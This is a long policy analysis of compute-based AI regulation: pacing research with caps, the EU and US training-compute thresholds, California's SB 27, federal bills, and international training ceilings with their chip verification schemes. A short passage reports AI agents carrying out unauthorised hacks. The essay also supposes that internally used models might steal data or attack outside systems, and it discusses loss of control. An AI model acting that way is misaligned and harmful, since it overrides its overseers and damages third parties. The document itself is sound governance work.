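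Parrack's numbers also give a rough limit on how strict a cap could be before the lead began to shrink. The factor of 1.9 is roughly the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, cutting the research share from 66% to 15% makes research 2.1 times slower. The American developer would then work at about 90% of the speed of a Chinese rival that kept its share at 66%. With a cap of 20%, the two would work at about the same speed. A 15% cap would shrink the lead slowly, provided export controls still kept advanced chips from China and the American developer could protect its models from theft. Parrack argues that frontier developers are not on track to stop a foreign government from stealing their models, and that pacing would give them time to improve their security.

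### Chips and methods that pile up

Another objection is that a slowdown allows a sudden jump in capability once it ends. As Lifland points out, a rule that delays only training runs would let unused methods build up, just as a limit on pretraining loss would. A cap on research compute reduces this buildup because it also slows the discovery of methods.

Limiting the pace of research does not stop companies from buying chips, however. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) examines a much longer pause, under an international deal that would halt improvements in methods from about 2030 while chips kept accumulating. Total compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project, which designed the deal, estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an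 explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take a day or less.

By the same rule, a short cap would have a milder effect. If compute quadruples in a year, the explosion would be about 2.6 times as fast, fitting a year of progress into less than five months. That would still undo part of the benefit if safety researchers had not used the delay well.

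Forethought would rather halt growth in the number of chips first and let methods improve slowly, though it is unsure whether this is the safer approach. The drawbacks are that methods are easier to steal than chips, and that relying on them may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. But a government could allow more chips later if it changed its mind, whereas it would find it very hard to destroy data centers that were already making money.

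In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points when safety research achieves nothing, because the developer resumes with more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This result depends on the assumption that a step forward is equally dangerous at any speed. If people need time to notice and correct problems, which is a main reason for pacing research, this faster progress could increase the risk.

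### Lives that faster progress might save

Slower research also delays any benefits of AI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists faster economic growth and new cures among the possible benefits. It supports moving compute and staff away from automated AI research only if that research crosses a threshold of severe risk.

About 60 million people, or 0.75% of everyone alive, die each year, which puts a rough upper limit on the lives that could be lost by delaying advanced AI for a year. Even if advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe falls by 67 points. With a starting risk of 5%, it would fall by almost five points. A loss of control might not kill everyone, so these figures overstate the lives saved, but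 both are well above 0.75 points. Someone who thought the total risk was below 0.75% would have good reason to oppose the delay.

The economist Charles Jones asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from being richer. A simplified version of the calculation starts by valuing a year of life at six times what a person consumes in a year. AI then either kills everyone, with probability p, or makes everyone ten times as rich. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, becoming ten times as rich adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the value of 6. The gamble is worth taking if

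(1 − p) × (6 + 2.3) > 6

which means a risk of up to 28%. If extra income matters less and less, so that well-being approaches a maximum, the same increase might add only 0.9, and the acceptable risk falls to 13%. Longer lives change the answer more than higher incomes do. If AI doubled the years people had left, they could accept a risk of up to 50% for that reason alone.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people now alive. It compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some way to stop aging. In the paper's simplest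 model, success raises remaining life expectancy from about 40 years to about 1,400, so building superintelligence increases expected lifespan at any risk up to 97%.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow for safety progress and for people valuing distant years less. In many of them, accepting a high risk is still worthwhile, and the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before using it fully. In an online discussion of the paper, he said that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. Including future generations would make extinction much worse and strengthen the case for waiting.

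The 97% figure applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, whereas pacing only delays it. By the same arithmetic, a delay can increase life expectancy. If building now carries a 75% risk of dying in a catastrophe, a person could expect to live about 350 more years on average. If a year's delay lowered that risk to 8%, an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying during that year could expect about 1,160 more years.

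## Laws and bills that use a size threshold

Most laws that mention a model's size use it as a reporting threshold. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would go further and cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for research. Even the reporting laws have led to arguments over where to set the threshold.

### The European threshold of 10^25

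The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities could cause harm across the EU market. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can order a model off the market, and it can fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

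Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. The Act's preamble describes training compute, on which the threshold is based, as one of several rough indicators of capability.

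The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold as technology develops, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make smaller training runs more capable. But more efficient hardware makes computation cheaper and lets more companies reach 10^25, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the frontier. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change, normally within three months.

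Under the preamble, compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold along with compute used for training. A model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train would exceed the threshold if its developer had used another 4 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data.

### The American threshold of 10^26

American governments settled on a number ten times higher.

| Measure | Training compute | Additional test | Outcome |
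|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

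President Biden's order required developers to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their models and what their safety tests had found. The order did not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the number was to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousand times lower, which makes sense if a model's danger depends on its subject as well as its size. The order also covered owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

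SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties at the same threshold. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

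A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but mainly requires disclosure. Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares these two laws with one in Illinois. All three states rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

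SB 53 soon looked too narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, called this gap a mistake.

The 10^26 threshold may also miss many of the most capable models. SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. backslashN notes that Anthropic's figures, which put most of its 2026 models below 10^26, include it too. If Anthropic counts as the statute does, most of those models were not "frontier models" under California law. The company would still have duties if it had trained any model above the threshold, but SB 53 would not require it to publish a report on each of the smaller ones.

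California's AB 1, introduced on the same day as SB 27, would lower the state's threshold to 10^25 without making it a limit. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would also place outside evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement, and add self-improving AI to the law's list of catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, endorses the bill as closer to what SB 53 should have been.

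### How SB 27 would limit research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, applies to "very large frontier developers". Lifland and colleagues describe these as companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research, including compute and pay, in the past 12 months. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) puts the number of such companies at five.

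From 1 April 2027, the bill would set a maximum share of compute that such a company could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The introduced text leaves the percentage blank. For a company that now spends 66% of its compute on research and doubles its total compute every six months, the rough calculation used earlier for a 15% cap gives very different delays:

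| Cap on research | Research compute falls by a factor of | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 months |
| 30% | 2.2 | 7 months |
| 15% | 4.4 | 13 months |

The second rule is a waiting period, whose length is also blank. After last changing the weights of a model above 10^25, a company would have to wait before using the model to automate frontier research or using the model's output to improve the company's training methods. Meanwhile, the company could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work. Any change to the weights restarts the waiting period, so a company that updated its model every week would have to set aside an unchanged copy for its researchers.

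Customers could therefore have a company's newest model months before its own researchers could use it to speed up their work. The aim is to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect once AI does most of the research, because the length of each cycle then matters more.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the rate of progress, such as longer delays before internal use, or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz thinks these powers could extend to an absolute limit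 on capability. If so, SB 27 could lead to a ceiling on models, although the bill sets no maximum size.

The companies would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their compute, and how much employees think AI speeds up their work.

### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They mainly criticize both rules for covering only models above 10^25 operations. A company could train a new model just under the threshold and use it for research immediately. They think training methods probably improve fast enough that this model would beat the older, larger ones the company could use after a waiting period of several months.

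Whether they are right depends on how large the older model is and how fast methods improve. The table shows how long it would take for a new model trained with 10^25 operations to match an older, larger one, using the range of estimates for algorithmic progress.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Older model used 3 × 10^25 | Older model used 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months |
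| 16-fold | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 7 months |

If the waiting period were longer than the time in the table, a company would do better to use a new small model than to wait for a large one. With a 3 × 10^25 model and sixfold progress, for example, a two-year waiting period would hold back the company's research tools by only about seven months. California could not fix this by making the wait longer. The exemption does little harm if the wait is short and the older models are very large. But Anthropic has disclosed that many of its models used well under 10^26, which suggests that the first column may often apply.

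Lifland and colleagues want the legislature to remove or revise the exemption. Applying the waiting period to every model at a company that already meets the $1 billion test would not affect start-ups. But the test counts only spending on research into models above 10^25, so a company could drop below $1 billion and escape the bill by moving enough of its research to smaller models. The legislature would therefore have to change both the exemption and the test.

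### Enforcement and timing

Companies could manipulate the bill's measure of compute, because it counts operations and lets each company choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has two equal groups of chips, one for research and one for serving customers, so the true research share is 50%. If the customer-serving chips use less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do twice as many operations a second, the reported research share falls to 33%. A company with many kinds of chip could shift work between them to lower the figure further.

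A percentage cap also lets research grow along with a company's total compute. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, an OpenAI employee, supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about percentage caps. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, supports the bill, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support it.

SB 27 would not require independent checks of the compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not audit companies before then. California has already started preparing for outside checks with a law on certifying independent verification organizations, which Newsom signed in September 2026, according to the recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Requiring verification sooner would probably strengthen SB 27 more than tightening its cap, since an unaudited company could report whatever share the cap allowed.

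The maximum fine also depends on a percentage that the bill leaves blank. The attorney general could seek a court order and a fine, per violation per day, of up to $1 million or that percentage of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. There would be no criminal charges. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, which a company spending billions on research might accept. If the percentage were 0.1%, a company with revenue of $20 billion would face fines of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year.

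Lifland and colleagues also worry that research could move to companies the bill doesn't cover. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and that work would not count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then buy the start-up or learn its methods. Preventing this would require restricting what ordinary customers do with a model, which SB 27 otherwise avoids.

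The cap may start too late for these details to matter. One of the group's forecasters thinks there is about an even chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would start. The group estimates, "quite optimistically", that the bill might give people one more year. Because the group supports the bill and advised a sponsor, its criticisms are more credible than its estimate of the benefits. All of its criticisms call for a stricter law, so it leaves out the costs to customers and the risk that research moves to other countries.

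The April date is also ambitious for the legislature. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, and taking effect sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. A separate bill, SB 11, would go further than SB 27 by imposing a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium in the December package as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI.

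### Federal bills

The FRONTIER Act began as a fairly conventional threshold bill. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the version that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July. That version would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, let the Commerce Department change that number by rule, and given larger developers more duties, with the very largest required to hire licensed auditors. A revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

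Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the requirement applies only to release, so a developer could still use an unapproved model for its own research. That model might steal data, attack outside systems or help build a more dangerous successor.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The center could use limits on inputs to cap the size of training runs, which would be a complexity limit in the ordinary sense. To limit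 the growth of capabilities, it would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a compute limit written into the draft today would be about 15 times too high by then, so it makes sense to let the center set the limit.

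Congress could also remove the states' power to act. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would place its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. This could conflict with some of California's proposals (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. But in September, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would combine a power to block models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). They had not published a text.

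### Whether a 10^25 line would catch start-ups

A draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post). In November he added that the rule would protect Anthropic from competitors because large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

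Some arithmetic supports the first part of his objection. On chips with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs around $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies, as long as they spend the savings on larger training runs. A start-up that only wants a model as good as last year's will need less compute each year and may drop below the threshold.

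A badly written rule could cover small companies. Many start-ups adapt a large model that someone else has published, and if the law counted the original training compute towards a start-up's total, a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning could make it a frontier developer. Under the Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25.

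Supporters of the California bills reply that the heavy restrictions would apply only to frontier developers. Mowshowitz argues that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, the reverse of what Sacks fears. The supporters' reply is strong for SB 27, because a start-up that trained one $14 million model would be far below its $1 billion spending test. It is weaker for any law that relies only on the 10^25 compute threshold. A revenue or spending test can protect small companies without raising that threshold, but it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

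Sacks also exaggerates how far 10^25 is from the frontier. EconoTimes reports that he compared it with leading models at about 10^27, which is a hundred times higher. A few days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, and possibly below 10^25. Raising the threshold to 10^27 to spare start-ups would probably exempt most of the models the law was meant to cover.

Safety advocates criticized the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could have made it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Both sets of critics could be right, because a bill with a low threshold can cover many companies and still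 impose duties too weak to stop a dangerous release.

In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Courts would then make developers pay for harm their products caused, and no one would have to set a threshold number of operations. Liability should work well for harms that a company can afford to compensate, such as a deleted database. It gives much less protection against a catastrophe, because a company that owes a trillion dollars in damages loses no more than one that owes just enough to bankrupt it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would also let the government stop a model before it does harm.

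## Proposals for a worldwide ceiling on training

A law in California or the United States leaves developers in other countries free to train models of any size, so several groups want a worldwide ceiling. The two most detailed proposals set it at 10^24 and 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. The lower ceiling leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to enforce, since it forbids training runs that need only a few racks of chips.

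### From a six-month pause to a treaty

The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier without disclosing its training compute, so an inspector could not have determined which training runs the letter covered.

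In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft text for a worldwide moratorium, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2024, Andrea Miotti and colleagues published *A Narrow Path*, which proposed halting work on the most powerful models for 20 years. A single international body would do any remaining frontier development. Once that system was stable, scientists would work on ways to measure intelligence and to build AI that is safe by design.

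Under *A Narrow Path*, the authorities could order a developer, or the company whose chips it uses, to shut a model down in an emergency. One reader objected that a shutdown would cost these companies so much that they might hesitate. The reader suggested letting the regulator shut models down directly, and letting companies sue for damages if it did so needlessly.

### Aguirre's caps on total compute and speed

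Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the institute behind the pause letter, proposed two caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). One limits the compute that goes into a model's output to 10^27 operations in total. The other limits a running AI system to 10^20 operations a second.

The total includes the compute used to prepare data. If a small model learned from a larger one, the total also includes the compute used to train the larger one, so a developer could not get under the cap by distillation. Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was more than anyone had used at the time, and expected to adjust it as people learned how capability grows with compute.

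In the discussion that backslashN started, Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If his figures are right, the cap would stop that run but would probably have allowed every Claude model released in 2026.

The speed cap covers computation during use, which a limit on training does not, but it is loose. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 operations per token, so the cap would allow 100 million tokens a second. That is enough for a million copies to work together, each writing 100 tokens a second, and a developer could use them to automate a great deal of research.

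Aguirre would rely on the chips to check compliance. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a signed message within a millisecond can be at most 150 kilometers away. Linked chips that together do more than 10^18 operations a second, about the capacity of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. A single company could act as governor, or several parties could all have to sign the permission.

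The United States would pause first and urge other countries to follow, but could resume if they refused. Once there was an agreement, its members would deny advanced chips to countries that had not joined. An international agency could lower the cap as training methods improved, or raise it if developers could prove that larger models were safe.

### MIRI's ban above 10^24

MIRI wants a much lower ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

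| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval in advance, monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

People could keep using any model that existed when the agreement took effect, however large. Customers would lose nothing on the first day but would miss most later improvements. Some reinforcement learning on the old models would remain legal. A model with 50 billion active parameters could make about 12 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each before reaching 10^23 operations.

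MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of thresholds. The group would rather limit capability directly, but capability tests may come too late. It therefore set the ceiling below the training compute of models near the 2025 frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. A run at the ceiling would cost about $1 million. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident.

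MIRI acknowledges that this is a gamble, because 10^24 operations might be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. It assumed the agreement would take one to two years to start. If methods improve sixfold a year, after two years 10^24 operations would achieve what took 3.6 × 10^25 in 2025, about nine times the compute of DeepSeek-R1. The ceiling would by then be, in effect, well above the level MIRI chose as a precaution.

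Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility declared to the coalition. Each member would have 120 days to find such groups on its territory and move them into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing. In a data center that only serves customers, they could require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster ones. They could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared jobs and compare the results. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access at first, because the owners of today's chips could probably bypass remote monitoring. They think secure chip mechanisms of the kind Aguirre relies on might take two to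 five years to develop.

### What would happen to a state that refuses

Under the MIRI draft, members would not sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to a country outside the agreement. If that country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb the country's data centers, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

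The threat is most credible against a small country that depends on imports. Even then it may fail, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A threat to bomb data centers is much less credible between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

The draft also lets the United States and China each block inspections of their own sites, because inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of the whole executive council, and they are its only initial members. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but the other country would then have to tolerate the refusal or escalate. To make up for this, the draft relies on each country's spies and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

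*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder scheme that would use only chip exports as leverage. An international agency like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The import ban would put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does.

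Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign their agreement, and suggest reaching it in stages. The two countries could begin with a joint declaration and early research on verification, then tell each other about data centers and large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports this kind of preparation, arguing for "building the brakes" in case stronger evidence appears that AI development has to slow down.

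### Plan A and supervised progress

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a deal called Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners.

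Plan A differs from MIRI's agreement mainly in letting capability keep rising under supervision. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would grow quickly in the early 2030s and pause in the middle of the decade at the level of a human genius. Researchers would use the pause to work on alignment, and companies would then deploy millions of AI systems at that level. Because Plan A sets its main stopping point by capability, it needs tests that still work on models as able as the best human experts.

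To check compliance, the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips, in audited data centers. The verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes about ten years before someone could secretly gather enough compute. If the world had 20 million H100s, the untracked 1.5% would be 300,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten days. Gathering that many in one place would probably expose them, and chips scattered among thousands of owners would be much less useful, so the size of the largest group of chips anyone can hide matters more than the percentage tracked.

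MIRI's draft agreement would last until specific conditions were met, such as a record over several years of solving alignment problems. Plan A has a date and a sequence of steps, so it seems to have more of an exit plan. One commenter on *New report*, an announcement of MIRI's agreement, doubted this because MIRI's agreement also creates a body that can change the rules. Dean and Larsen would accept either plan as the lasting arrangement to follow their cap on research compute.

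### How many chips a violator would have to hide

The ceiling determines how large a secret project would have to be. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 80,000 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s from its electricity use and its suppliers' records. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. By that standard, inspectors could enforce Aguirre's ceiling but could easily miss a violation of MIRI's, which would take 80 chips running for a year. MIRI says its limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

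One commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds concluded that a ceiling should depend on what inspectors can enforce. If 10^20 operations were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do the training in a little over a day, and no inspection system would help.

For larger projects, monitoring is more promising because so few companies can make AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's most advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to track, but Scher and colleagues insist that these must be found too, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

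In December 2026, backslashN argued that Kaplan's disclosure that most 2026 Claude models were trained with little compute was bad news for any agreement that relies on counting chips. Plan A would make new training methods public, assuming that only monitored data centers would have enough compute to use them. But if a frontier model needs no more than 10^26 operations, a secret project with 8,000 chips could train one in a year. Another commenter concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long as its authors hoped.

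Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the strongest models may need more than 10^26 operations. This is a fair reply for 2026, but a weaker one if methods keep improving before a deal starts. If they improved sixfold a year for three years, training that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 5 × 10^23, which 150 chips could do in 90 days. By 2030, chip counting probably could not stop a secret project from matching the Claude models of 2026. Plan A mainly needs to stop projects from building superintelligence, and chip counting might still do that if superintelligence takes far more compute.

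### Whether a ceiling would slow the search for better methods

If researchers needed large training runs to discover better methods, a ceiling would slow those discoveries too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 improvements to pretraining used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the original research paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

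Many of the discoveries took little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations. The 16 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could repeat them in under two hours. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, because they only made the same calculation run more efficiently. Some of these still needed powerful hardware, such as ZeRO, which researchers tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

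Limiting each project to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

His estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. They therefore understate the compute behind the discoveries, though researchers under a cap would waste less. Among improvements that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations also grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical one would need 10^24 operations by 2028, so a ceiling might slow progress more than the historical record suggests.

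### Banning research into methods

Because many discoveries would still be possible under a ceiling, Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered groups of chips, and better designs and manufacturing for AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. The ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

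The paper calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but says there is no alternative. It cites American nuclear law, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether such a rule violates free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

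The boundary between permitted and prohibited research would be hard to draw, because a method invented for drug discovery may also improve language models. Officials would have to judge research before anyone knew its results, and cautious scientists would probably avoid permitted topics close to the boundary.

Officials would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and small groups could work on cheap methods without attracting attention.

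AI systems that do research make the ban harder to enforce, because officials can't find out what a secret group of AI agents is working on by interviewing known scientists. When MIRI wrote its draft, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. By the end of 2026, models were doing a growing share of research at the leading companies, and the draft would let people keep using them. Under an agreement signed now, officials would therefore have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would require more invasive controls.

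### Who would hold power under a ceiling

A worldwide ceiling gives a lot of power to whoever runs it. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto changes to the rules, while other countries could only make recommendations. Both would also see the code and data of every monitored training run, including their competitors' runs. The draft's council would review any attack on a data center afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so it could not censure either country without that country's agreement.

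Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in the world. A ceiling would prevent this while it lasted. That is a good reason to prefer some ceiling to none, but it does not justify giving two governments so much control over everyone else's research.

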